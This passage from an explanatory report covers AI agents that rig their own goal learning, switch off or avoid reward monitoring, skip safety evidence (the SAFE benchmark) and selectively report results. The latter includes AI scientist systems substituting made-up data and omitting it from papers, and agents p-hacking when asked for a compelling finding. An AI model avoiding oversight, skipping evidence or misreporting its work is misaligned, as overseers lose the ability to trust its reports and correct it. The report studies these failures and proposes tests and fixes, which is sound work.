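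When both parents would say "doctor", the standard robot chose not to ask them, even though asking carried no penalty. Hearing the answer would have replaced its mixed goal with one that had a maximum reward of 1, so the robot scored higher by its own measure if it never asked. An overseer who checked only for disobeyed instructions would find nothing wrong, because nobody had given the robot any.

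When the answers were independent, the robot asked the father only because he was nearer. It had no way to push the answer towards banking, yet it pursued the wrong goal half the time. Convenience can therefore affect which goal an agent learns, even when the agent has nothing to gain by steering the answer.

### Fixing the goal with a counterfactual

The counterfactual repair works for any learning process. The designer picks a default policy, *π*₀, and the agent's goal becomes whatever it would have learned by following that policy. In each possible world *μ*, the probability of a goal *R* is

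*P*(*R* | *μ*) = Σₕ *P*(*h* | *π*₀, *μ*) *P*(*R* | *h*),

which does not contain the agent's actual policy.

Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If the agent must maximise a reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it cannot change its goal, but if someone will write the reward in an hour, the agent can write its own. The fix is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but gains nothing by doing so. Armstrong's biased-coin method for systems that answer questions is a version of the same idea.

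The repair has several drawbacks. The designer has to choose the default in advance, and that choice can determine the goal. If the robots' default had been to visit the father, his answers would have counted as correct. The designer also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, and the agent has to work out what would have happened in a situation that never occurred. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who makes a thorough repair therefore gives up some of the freedom to correct the agent later, which was a major reason for letting it learn its goal from people.

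Using the answer people would have given is also harder to justify if their preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose preferences can shift, partly because of what the AI does, so the same event can be good by one set of preferences and bad by another. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may give an AI an incentive to influence people in questionable ways in such cases. For example, an agent might persuade a manager to stop caring about minor flaws in a release, then ask what the manager wants. The manager would answer sincerely, but the agent would have shaped that answer before asking.

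### When the agent does not always see its reward

An agent can also affect what it learns by avoiding feedback. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this. In an ordinary Markov decision process, a standard model of learning by trial and error, the agent sees the state of its environment at each step, takes an action and receives a reward. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action.

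The monitored version adds a monitor, such as a person or a sensor, which controls whether the agent sees the reward. The agent's own actions can affect the monitor. The agent should maximise the expected value of

Σₜ *γ*ᵗ⁻¹ (*r*ᵉₜ + *r*ᵐₜ),

where *r*ᵉₜ is the reward from the environment at step *t*, *r*ᵐₜ is any reward or cost that comes from the monitoring itself, and *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The agent does not see *r*ᵉₜ directly. It sees what the monitor shows it, which may be a blank, written ⊥.

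The reward still counts when the agent doesn't see it. If a household robot spills water while the owner is out, the lack of feedback doesn't mean the owner approves. The robot has still done something the owner dislikes, even if the floor dries before anyone comes home.

Parisi and colleagues show what goes wrong if an agent treats a blank as zero. In their example, the agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between B and C earns 1 and loses 1, for a total of 0. A round trip between A and B earns 2 and loses 10, for a total of −8. The agent can request monitoring for any move without penalty, and it learns to request it for the move that earns 2 and decline it for the move that loses 10. The trip between A and B then appears to be worth 2. By declining to observe the loss, the agent replaces its real goal with an easier one, as the robot did when it asked neither parent.

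### When switching off monitoring is optimal

An agent that declines monitoring may still be doing the right thing. Parisi and colleagues tested several learning methods on a 3 × 3 grid where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and, in the harder versions, lost 10 for stepping on a penalty square. Each step with monitoring on reduced the reward by 0.2. In the hardest version, the agent had to press a button to switch monitoring on or off. The optimal policy was to avoid the penalties and reach the goal without monitoring, switching it off on the way if it was on at the start.

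The agent needs monitoring while it is learning where the penalties are. Once it knows, seeing the reward again cannot change what it does, so it should not give up reward to be monitored. An overseer who sees an agent switch off its monitoring can't tell from that alone whether the agent has learned enough or is avoiding bad scores. Its later behaviour is better evidence. On the grid, agents that had learned the rewards properly kept avoiding the penalty squares when unmonitored, while those that treated unseen rewards as zero walked over them.

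In this model, monitoring only shows the agent its reward. In practice, it may also let a person catch a mistake the agent doesn't know it is making. Unless the designer includes that benefit in *r*ᵐ, an agent may switch off monitoring that its overseer still needs.

### What the learning algorithms achieve

Ignoring the blanks does not work either. Agents that learned only from the rewards they saw kept paying for monitoring, and acted at random when the button was off. The method that succeeded in all three versions of the grid kept a running average of the rewards seen for each action in each state, and used it to fill in the blanks. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method finds an optimal policy in the long run if three conditions hold:

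- The agent can get from any situation to any other.
- Every reward is visible in at least some circumstances.
- The monitor is truthful, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing.

The agent still has to collect enough observations, and a common way of exploring fails here. An optimistic agent assumes that anything untried is excellent until it learns otherwise. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, place such an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. It can see what a coin is worth only if it first gives up some reward to press a button. The agent always judges pressing the button to be a waste, so it never finds out that the left coin is small and keeps collecting it because it is closer.

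One solution is to separate exploring from earning rewards. From time to time, the agent heads for whichever combination of state and action it has tried least, regardless of the reward it expects. Of the methods tested, only this one found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs across all environments and monitors. But the agent tries everything repeatedly, including actions that lead to penalties, so the method is unsafe where some mistakes are permanent.

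An agent may never be able to see some rewards, for instance because no sensor covers part of a building. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for such cases. In some episodes, the agent looks for rewards it has not yet seen. In the others, it follows the best policy it knows while assuming the worst about any reward it has never observed. If one path leads to gold, another to a snake and a third to something the agent can never see, it eventually chooses the gold, even if the third path leads to a greater treasure.

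The algorithm beat the 2024 exploration method on 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and roughly matched it on the other five. It also came with the first upper limit on learning time in monitored problems. The limit grows in proportion to 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so rewards that show up half as often can take twice as long to learn. In one task where monitoring worked only 5% of the time, an agent that knew in advance how the monitor behaved needed 30% fewer steps on average.

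These methods count individual states, which is impossible when there are too many. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, instead trained neural networks to predict unseen rewards for a simulated plant-watering robot. When monitoring was optional but reduced the robot's reward, the robot soon learned to water the plants without it. When feedback was available in only half of the room, the robot watered plants properly in both halves. But when the researchers put cacti in the unmonitored half, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants, although watering a cactus carried a penalty it never saw.

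A more cautious version of the robot trained many reward models and planned using the ones that predicted the worst results. It watered one type of unfamiliar plant about a fifth as often as the original robot, and watered familiar plants slightly more. So an agent can learn to be careful where it has no feedback, but only if its models make different predictions about what it might find there.

### Rewards that are visible but wrong

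All these algorithms rely on a truthful monitor. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers what happens when the reward an agent observes may differ from the true one. In its example, a robot observes a high reward whenever it stands in the shower. That reward may be an error, in which case the robot should do something else, such as baking cakes. But as far as the robot can tell, the shower reward may be correct and the reward for cakes may be the error.

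The paper proves that no agent can be sure of doing well without some assumption about how rewards can be wrong. More observations through the same faulty channel do not help. A designer needs some reason to trust particular observations, such as a person having checked them by another method. For the same reason, a reviewer shouldn't treat an agent's high recorded reward as proof that it has learned the right goal.

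### Testing an agent's questions

A reviewer can check a learning process without knowing everything about how the agent works.

1. List the actions that can change the learned goal. Include each person the agent could ask, the timing and wording of its questions (which may also mislead the person), the option to ask nobody, and any way of switching off feedback.
2. For each action, estimate how likely each goal is to result, using only what the agent would know before acting. Past answers from the same people are a good source.
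3. Compare the estimates. If the expected goal depends on the action, the process is riggable. Repeat the comparison for later stages, when the agent may be able to predict the answers.
4. If the expected goals match, put the same individual cases to each person. Matching averages can hide disagreements like those between the independent parents. Check also whether the agent can change which goal goes with which situation, as in the chess example.
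5. Change which goal is easier and run the agent again. If it starts asking someone else, the ease of the goal is probably influencing its questions.

Suppose the agent in the release example must find out whether to ship by Friday or fix every known flaw first. It expects a reward of 90 if its goal is to ship by Friday and 30 if its goal is to fix the flaws. The product manager chooses Friday in 80% of such cases and the security engineer in 30%. The agent's expected reward is therefore 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 if it asks the manager and 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48 if it asks the engineer. The process is riggable, and the agent gains 30 by asking the manager instead of the engineer.

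The company could decide in advance whose answer counts. The agent could then no longer choose between the two, but it might still ask on a day when the manager is under pressure to ship, or mention the deadline and leave out the flaws. The company would also have to set the timing and wording of the question, or repeat the test for each version the agent could use.

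## Checking whether the agent will skip evidence it needs

An agent with a settled goal may still fail to look for the facts it needs. Good's theorem does not rule this out, because looking for facts may take effort, knowing them may create duties, and other people may react to what the agent knows. The agent also may not choose by expected payoff.

In the release example, the audit is worth 40 to an agent that can open it for free. Suppose that company policy requires the agent to run a security review after any flag, and that the agent loses 200 on each review. The audit raises a flag 24% of the time, so opening it leads to an average loss of 48 from reviews and leaves the agent 8 worse off overall.

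Now suppose there is no such duty, but the supervisor blames the agent for a failed release only if the agent had opened the audit. An agent that never looks earns 100 on each sound release and loses nothing on flawed ones, for an average of 80. An agent that opens the audit and follows it still expects only 60, because some flaws get past the audit and count against the agent. The agent therefore expects 20 more if it doesn't look, under a rule the supervisor may consider fair to an agent that couldn't have known about a flaw.

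### People who choose not to know

Most of the evidence on this kind of avoidance comes from people. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) used two versions of a game in which participants chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger.

| | Version 1: chooser / stranger | Version 2: chooser / stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| Option B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

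*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) recounts the results. Among choosers who knew they were playing version 1, 74% took option B, giving up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more. A second group knew only that the two versions were equally likely, but could click a button to find out for free which one they were playing. Of this group, 44% did not click, and 86% of those took option A. Only 37% of the people in the second group who were playing version 1 took option B.

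Anyone willing to give up $1 so that a stranger gets $4 should want to click. Suppose a chooser values each dollar the stranger receives at 50 cents. Without clicking, the best choice is A, which is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = $7.50. After clicking, the chooser can take B in version 1, worth $7.50, and A in version 2, worth $8.50. The average is $8, so the click is worth 50 cents. Clicking is worthless only to people who would keep the extra dollar anyway. They made up just 26% of the informed group, so some of the 44% who didn't click were probably avoiding a fact that would have changed their choice. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann describes another possibility, that some people sincerely think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know the consequences.

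Perhaps some participants couldn't be bothered to click. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, had choosers open one of two folders, so that staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. Still, 53% chose ignorance, although only 54 students took part. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) covers 33,603 decisions in experiments of this type. Across these experiments, 40% of participants avoided easily available information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received the information.

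How often people avoid information depends heavily on the set-up. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates from 16% to 73% across 14 studies. People avoid information less when it is cheaper, much less when the experiment reveals it by default, and more under time pressure. Some people who avoid it are probably inattentive rather than looking for an excuse. Others may expect to benefit from ignorance, since one experiment in the review found that it can protect people from blame, as it does under the supervisor's rule above.

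### Agents that dislike risk

A decision maker with no duties and no audience may still refuse free evidence if it is averse to risk in a particular way. Buchak (2010) argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* that this refusal can be rational when the risk that the evidence will mislead outweighs the possible gains if it doesn't.

Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, set out the theory of choice that Buchak later developed. List an action's possible payoffs from the worst, *u*₁, to the best, *u*ₙ, and let *P*ᵢ be the probability of getting at least *u*ᵢ. The agent starts with the worst payoff and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of its probability:

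*u*₁ + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ *r*(*P*ᵢ)(*u*ᵢ − *u*ᵢ₋₁).

If *r*(*P*) = *P*, this is the ordinary expected payoff. If *r*(*P*) = *P*², the agent weights an improvement that has a 50% chance by 1/4 instead of 1/2, so bad outcomes matter more.

Suppose such an agent can open a weak audit of the release for free. The audit clears half of sound releases and a quarter of flawed ones.

| Plan | Ordinary expected payoff | Score with *r*(*P*) = *P*² |
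|---|---|---|
| Hold the release back without looking | 0 | 0 |
| Ship without looking | 20 | −44 |
| Open the audit and ship if it is clean | 25 | −13 |

An ordinary agent gains 5 by opening the audit. The risk-averse agent does best by holding the release back without opening the audit. It can't open the audit and still hold the release back after a clean result, because that result would raise the chance of soundness to 89% and shipping would then score +16. The agent foresees that it would ship, so it leaves the audit closed.

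The main reply is that a rational agent should choose the best plan in advance and stick to it. Ye shows in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that such an agent never loses by looking at the evidence, since it can still follow any plan it could have followed without it. In this case, the agent would open the audit and hold the release back whatever the result. Campbell-Moore and Salow grant that this saves the rule that free evidence is worth having, but only "somewhat trivially". The agent reads the audit and ignores it, and it must refuse to ship even when shipping looks better. Critics of the reply think a rational agent should choose afresh at each point, using the preferences it has then.

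The disagreement matters less when the evidence is strong. With the original audit, which clears 90% of sound releases and 20% of flawed ones, the same risk-averse agent chooses to look at the result because doing so scores 28. A designer who wants a cautious agent should therefore check how it treats weak evidence, and could set the rule for acting on a result before the agent sees it.

### The SAFE benchmark

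Tafveez directly tested whether language models inspect evidence before they act. In the SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation) benchmark, a model plays a professional who must decide whether to deploy an AI system, such as a clinical director with an emergency triage assistant. If the model inspects the safety evidence instead of deploying at once, it sees a finding and then decides whether to halt, proceed or deploy with a partial fix. The payoffs are again +100 for success, −150 for failure after deployment and 0 for halting.

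| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Field | Healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity, drug discovery |
| Stated chance of finding an issue | 10%, 40%, 70% |
| Severity of past issues | Negligible, low, medium, high |
| Cost of inspecting | 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or a mandatory review that may cancel the project |
| Form of the evidence | A named report, a report that may exist in the records, or unsorted background records |

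The combinations make 900 environments, and four models each ran five times in every environment. The rates below come from the environments with a named report.

| Model | Inspected overall | Negligible to high severity | 10% to 70% chance of an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% to nearly 100% | Nearly 100% throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% |
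| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% |

Severity affected how often the models inspected far more than the stated probability did, with most of the increase coming between low and medium severity. Changing the stated probability shifted no model's inspection rate by more than 21 percentage points, and o3 inspected slightly less at 70% than at 40%. The models also inspected less when doing so lost them more points, except for Opus, which almost always inspected. An agent trying to avoid trouble would be expected to inspect less when asking for the report would trigger a review that might cancel the project, but Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 inspected nearly every time in that case, and o3 inspected more often too.

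### What the payoffs recommend

The payoffs make it possible to work out when a model should inspect. Suppose that every issue causes a failure if the model deploys, and that a model which finds one halts. Let *p* be the chance of an issue and *c* the cost of inspecting. Skipping is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 150*p* and inspecting is worth 100(1 − *p*) − *c*, so inspecting is better by

150*p* − *c*.

| Cost of inspecting | 10% chance of an issue | 40% | 70% |
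|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +15 | +60 | +105 |
| 10 | +5 | +50 | +95 |
| 30 | −15 | +30 | +75 |
| 60 | −45 | 0 | +45 |

A model that maximised its points would inspect at two of the four costs when the chance of an issue is 10%, and at all four when it is 70%, so its inspection rate would rise by 50 percentage points. If we include the mandatory-review condition and assume that probability makes no difference there, the rise is still 40 percentage points. By this standard, every model responded too weakly to probability, and Opus, which inspected almost regardless, hardly responded at all.

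But the assumption that every issue causes a failure doesn't fit all the scenarios. The prompts describe negligible issues as having no functional impact, so finding one shouldn't change the decision. Let *q* be the chance that an issue causes a failure. Deploying with a known issue is worth 100 − 250*q*, so finding one is a reason to halt only if *q* is above 40%. Above that level, inspecting is better by *p*(250*q* − 100) − *c*.

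If medium and high issues always caused failures and milder ones never did, an ideal model would ignore probability in half of the scenarios. Its overall inspection rate would then rise by only 25 points, or 20 with the mandatory-review condition. Sonnet's rise of 21 points would be about right, while GPT-5.5's 14 and o3's 13 would still be low. The models may have sensibly treated severity as a sign of how likely a failure was. Because the prompts don't give *q*, the benchmark can't show how much of the weak response to probability was a mistake.

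The same arithmetic suggests that Opus often inspected more than was best for its score. It inspected 85% of the time when past issues were negligible, sometimes spending points on a report that was unlikely to change its decision. A hospital might still prefer Opus, because the score doesn't count harm to patients.

These figures compare inspecting with deploying blind because a model in SAFE can't cancel without inspecting first. If it could, a model facing a 70% chance of an issue should cancel rather than deploy blind, and the report would be worth 30 before its cost instead of 105.

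### Separating the cost of looking from the duty to act

To find out why models skipped evidence, Tafveez ran another experiment with 50 scenarios, in which the evidence was unsorted background records. Models either could look at the records without penalty or lost 60 points for looking. In some conditions, a model that found a problem had to fix it before deployment. Some prompts for these conditions included the fact that a fix might delay or cancel the project, and others left out the consequences.

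| Model | Free, no duty | Free, duty with possible delay or cancellation | 60 points, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |

Deducting points for looking reduced inspection in all four models. The duty deterred only Sonnet and o3, and their inspection rates recovered to 96% and 86% when the prompt didn't warn of a possible delay or cancellation. When looking carried a 60-point deduction, adding the duty and its warning raised inspection from 33% to 55% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 96% for Opus. Tafveez suggests that the wording may have made looking seem like a required procedure. Strategic ignorance means avoiding knowledge because of what it would oblige you to do, and people who practise it should inspect less when a duty is added. Tafveez therefore concludes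 that the models were mostly not practising it.

That conclusion is well supported for GPT-5.5 and Opus but less reassuring for o3, which declined free safety evidence in 60% of cases when a finding might have delayed or cancelled the launch. Tafveez attributes this to the threat to the payoff rather than to the duty itself, but either would give an overseer reason to worry. A model that would have halted on finding a problem loses little from a duty to fix it, while one that would have deployed anyway loses more. So o3's reluctance may mean that it expected to deploy despite a finding.

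The sample also included scenarios where models had already inspected less because the evidence was unsorted, so the exact rates don't describe the whole benchmark. The comparisons between conditions are more informative.

### Why asking the model is not enough

The models' explanations would not have revealed any of this. The models explained 99–100% of their decisions to skip as weighing expected costs and benefits. A second model classified the explanations and never found strategic ignorance, but it counted only explanations that presented ignorance itself as useful. A model could also avoid information for that reason without saying so.

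Tafveez then changed one detail at a time in selected cases where a model had skipped the evidence. Removing the cost led models to inspect the evidence in 91–100% of these cases, depending on the model, and raising the severity did so in 79–100%. Raising the probability to 70% changed only 9% of o3's decisions, 19% of GPT-5.5's and 30% of Sonnet's, but 66% of Opus's. Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in over 90% of its new explanations but usually made the same decision as before.

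Describing the evidence in the prompt as a report that might exist, instead of as unsorted records, changed 48–80% of the selected decisions, although the risk was the same. Only 20–68% of the new explanations mentioned the difference. Across the full benchmark, the form of the evidence changed few decisions, so this effect was concentrated in close cases. A reviewer who relied on the explanations would have overestimated the influence of probability and could easily have missed the influence of wording.

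### What a stylised test leaves out

In SAFE, the model is told that evidence exists, how much it costs and how often it contains a problem, but a working agent usually has to notice for itself that something is missing. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tests this more directly by replacing an agent's task description with "xxxx". The agent could ask what the task was, but GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action instead in 81.3% of its responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in simulated science tasks and 94.6% in a simulated online shop. In some responses, various models acknowledged that the task was missing but went ahead anyway. High inspection rates in SAFE may therefore overstate how often an agent would look for evidence without being told it exists.

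SAFE also covers only four models from two companies and a single decision with invented points. A model that suspected it was being tested might inspect more than it would in real use. The high-severity scenarios involve bias against a protected group, so some of their effect may come from the legal risk or the type of harm rather than its severity.

### Getting an agent to look

The simplest change is to make safety checks free to the agent. All four models inspected every time when inspecting was free and carried no duty. The company still has to pay for the check, but it may have good reason to. At a 10% chance of an issue, a check that costs 60 points leaves the agent 45 points worse off on average. If a failure would also cost customers more than 450 points, the check is worth paying for overall, and the agent should not have to weigh it against its own budget.

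The same applies to what happens after a check. A supervisor who blames an agent only for flaws revealed by audits it opened could instead hold it responsible for any flaw the audit would have revealed. In the release example, the agent could then no longer escape blame for those flaws by shipping without looking, so opening the audit would be the better choice.

For important checks, a designer can have the software block deployment until the agent has opened the audit. Where that is too rigid, the designer can make the audit open by default. Defaults like this sharply reduced avoidance in the experiments with people that Grossman and Hua review. The designer still has to test what the agent does with the result. In SAFE, once models had looked at the evidence, they halted in at least 88% of the cases that called for halting. But when GPT-5.5 and o3 chose a partial fix instead, they did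 not specify the fix concretely in over 90% of their explanations.

Before relying on an agent to choose its own checks, a designer can run it on the same decision many times and change only the stated probability of a problem. The prompt should also say how likely a problem is to cause a failure, so that the designer can work out when the agent should inspect. With SAFE's payoffs, if a problem always causes a failure, the agent should start inspecting at a probability of about 7% if inspecting deducts 10 points, 20% if it deducts 30, and 40% if it deducts 60. An agent that keeps skipping the inspection well above those levels is ignoring the risk. Repeating the test with differently worded prompts will show whether the agent is responding to the risk or to the phrasing.

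## Weighing results from experiments the agent chose

An agent that does look for evidence may search widely and report only what helps its case. Suppose the agent in the release example runs its own tests instead of opening an audit. Even if every result it reports is true, the report can mislead the supervisor, because the agent chose which tests to run, when to stop and which results to pass on.

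### The best of many

Statisticians often summarise a test by its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is really no effect. The assumption of no effect is called the null hypothesis, and a p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as "significant". A single test of a true null hypothesis therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For twenty independent tests, the chance of at least one is

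1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Suppose an agent runs all twenty experiments and reports only the best result, which has a p-value of 0.03. That p-value is correct, but if the experiments were independent and none had a real effect, there was still a 46% chance that at least one would produce a p-value of 0.03 or lower.

The same thing happens with scores. If twenty versions of a program are equally good and their measured scores differ only through normally distributed random error, the highest score averages about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner will look almost 4 points better than it is, on average. If the versions differ in quality, only part of the winner's lead over the mean is luck. On average, luck accounts for half of that lead when the real differences and the random errors have the same variance.

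In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), a search selected one configuration for its very low error on a physical quantity. The researchers retrained it ten times and never got an error as low. That alone is weak evidence that selection made the result look better than it was, since an ordinary run would have a one in eleven chance of beating ten others like it. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), three modified coding agents each led a first round of tests, but their gains on new tasks were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points, and even the largest did not pass the researchers' test.

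An agent can also mislead itself in this way and then build on the mistake. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the experiments that the agents interpreted as improvements, 91% were built on in later experiments, but only 16% truly beat the best result so far.

### Stopping when the result looks good

An agent can get a false alarm from a single experiment by testing the results as they come in. Suppose there is no effect, and the agent tests for one after each equal-sized batch of data, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. It will get a false alarm 14% of the time if it tests up to five times and 19% if it tests up to ten. If it can keep collecting data without limit, it is certain to get one eventually.

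A Bayesian reader, who updates a prior belief on the evidence, can sometimes ignore this. Let *d* be all the data so far and *θ* the true state. Then

*P*(*d* and stop | *θ*) = *P*(stop | *d*, *θ*) · *P*(*d* | *θ*).

If the agent uses only *d* to decide whether to stop, the first factor is the same for every *θ* and cancels out of the reader's calculation. The decision to stop then meets Grünwald and Halpern's condition for taking a message at face value.

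Suppose the agent keeps testing a release until the supervisor, who sees every result, is 95% confident that the release is sound. The supervisor starts at 80%, so the odds must rise from 4:1 to 19:1, a factor of 4.75. If the release is flawed, the chance that the results ever raise the odds that much is at most 1/4.75, or about 21%, however long the agent keeps testing. If the supervisor's prior and error rates are right, at most 5% of the releases that reach 95% confidence are flawed.

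The reader needs to know the agent's rule for when to stop testing if some of the data are missing. An agent that discards a bad series of tests and starts again can reach any target. The rule also matters if the agent used other knowledge to decide when to stop, for example if it noticed signs of a flaw while reading a log and stopped before the test that would have exposed the flaw. Even with complete data, a reader who takes the average score at face value will tend to overestimate quality, because the agent stopped when the average was high.

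Readers who don't want to rely on a prior can use time-uniform confidence sequences, ranges that stay valid however often someone checks the results. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, suggest them for researchers who keep adding runs until a result passes a threshold. These ranges are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, so the agent needs more data to reach the same conclusion.

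### An audit of AI scientist systems

AI scientist systems automate research from the first hypothesis to the finished paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, audited two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They asked four questions:

1. Do the systems choose easy benchmarks?
2. Do they use test data during training?
3. Do they report whichever measure of success looks best?
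4. Do they try several methods on the test data and report only the winner?

The task was to sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. Because the researchers invented it, the underlying models could not have memorised it, and the researchers could control its difficulty and add errors to the data.

For the first question, each system had to choose four of 20 datasets, listed in random order under disguised names. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it saw only the names, with 18.0% of its choices in the easiest group. When it also saw the best earlier score on each dataset, that share rose to 47.1%. Choosing easy datasets raises the headline score but leaves less room to beat earlier methods, so the choice is not clearly self-serving.

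For the second, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples wrong labels, so a legitimate method could score only about 80% or 70%. They found no use of test data in training. But in four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up, and reported accuracies between 97% and 100%. Both systems sometimes left such substitutions out of the papers they wrote.

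For the third, the systems could use two equally valid measures, and the researchers made one or the other look worse. Neither system consistently chose the measure that made its results look better. Agent Laboratory used only the first measure in all 20 runs with the measures in one order, but usually used both when the order was reversed. The AI Scientist v2 replaced both with its own measures in 40% of its runs.

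The fourth test exposed the most serious fault. Luo and colleagues took five candidate results from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their scores on training and validation data, which are meant for choosing between methods. They then reversed the order of the test scores, so the best candidate had the worst test score, and let each system choose again.

| Candidate the system chose | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
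|---|---|---|
| Best, original test scores | 78.5% | 82.0% |
| Best, reversed test scores | 43.5% | 31.5% |
| Worst, original test scores | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst, reversed test scores | 10.0% | 49.0% |

Once a system has used the test score to pick a winning method, that score can be high partly by luck, just as the best of twenty scores can be, and the paper has no unbiased measure left. This holds even though it is reasonable to prefer a method that does well on 10,000 test examples.

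### Which records exposed the faults

Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for each fault in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The table shows how often the model was right.

| Fault | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Use of test data in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Choosing results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
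| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. The logs helped because they showed results the paper left out, and the code showed how the system had split and used the data.

Even with all the records, the model wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects and missed about 22% of faulty ones. If one project in ten had a given fault, only about 22% of the model's flags would be correct, so a person would have to check each one. The researchers inserted some of the faults by hand, including the misuse of test data, which neither system had committed. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find.

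### Newer agents

The systems in that audit used models that are now old, but more capable agents still select their results. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The researchers asked agents for a "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Testing each outcome once at each date would produce a significant result in at most about 60% of trials if the outcomes were independent, so GPT-6-Luna must also have varied its analysis or the group it studied.

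The chosen analyses were usually sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's programs on new data with no effect, the programs produced a significant result only 4.1–5.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The error came from using the same data to choose a program and to test it.

Because an agent is a program, researchers can measure this selection by running it again. Gunsilius and colleagues draw random subsamples of the data and sort them by whether the agent's chosen analysis looks at least as good there as it did originally. They then give each subsample to a fresh copy of the agent and record whether it chooses the same analysis. If it does so with frequency *a*₁ on the favourable subsamples and *a*₀ on the others, a reported p-value *p* becomes

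*p a*₁ / (*p a*₁ + (1 − *p*) *a*₀).

The correction leaves *p* unchanged if the agent chooses the analysis equally often on favourable subsamples and on the others, and raises it to 1 if the agent chooses the analysis only on favourable ones. In a study of fast-food restaurants and the minimum wage, GPT-6-Luna chose its original analysis on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others, so the correction raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials with no effect, it cut false findings from 98% to 5.1%.

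Some agents try to correct for their searching by counting the tests they ran. But the correct count also includes tests they would have run if the data had looked different. On versions of the restaurant data with no real effect, GPT-6.1-Sol counted between 12 and 1,252 tests. In the simulated trials, agents never returned the corrected p-value as their main finding.

But agents don't always select favourable results. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose its analysis equally often whether or not the result looked good. It explained that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the full logs of two research projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Nobody had asked them for a compelling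 finding, which may explain part of the difference.

Findings about one generation of models may not hold for the next. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reported that agents told to favour or oppose immigration produced estimates that matched the assigned position. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna reported an effect in nearly every trial where none existed. A reviewer therefore needs to test the current model with the instructions it will receive.

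### An honest experiment designed to persuade

An agent can also slant the evidence without hiding anything. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a sender who chooses an experiment and must report its full result honestly. The receiver knows exactly how the experiment works and that the sender chose it for its own benefit.

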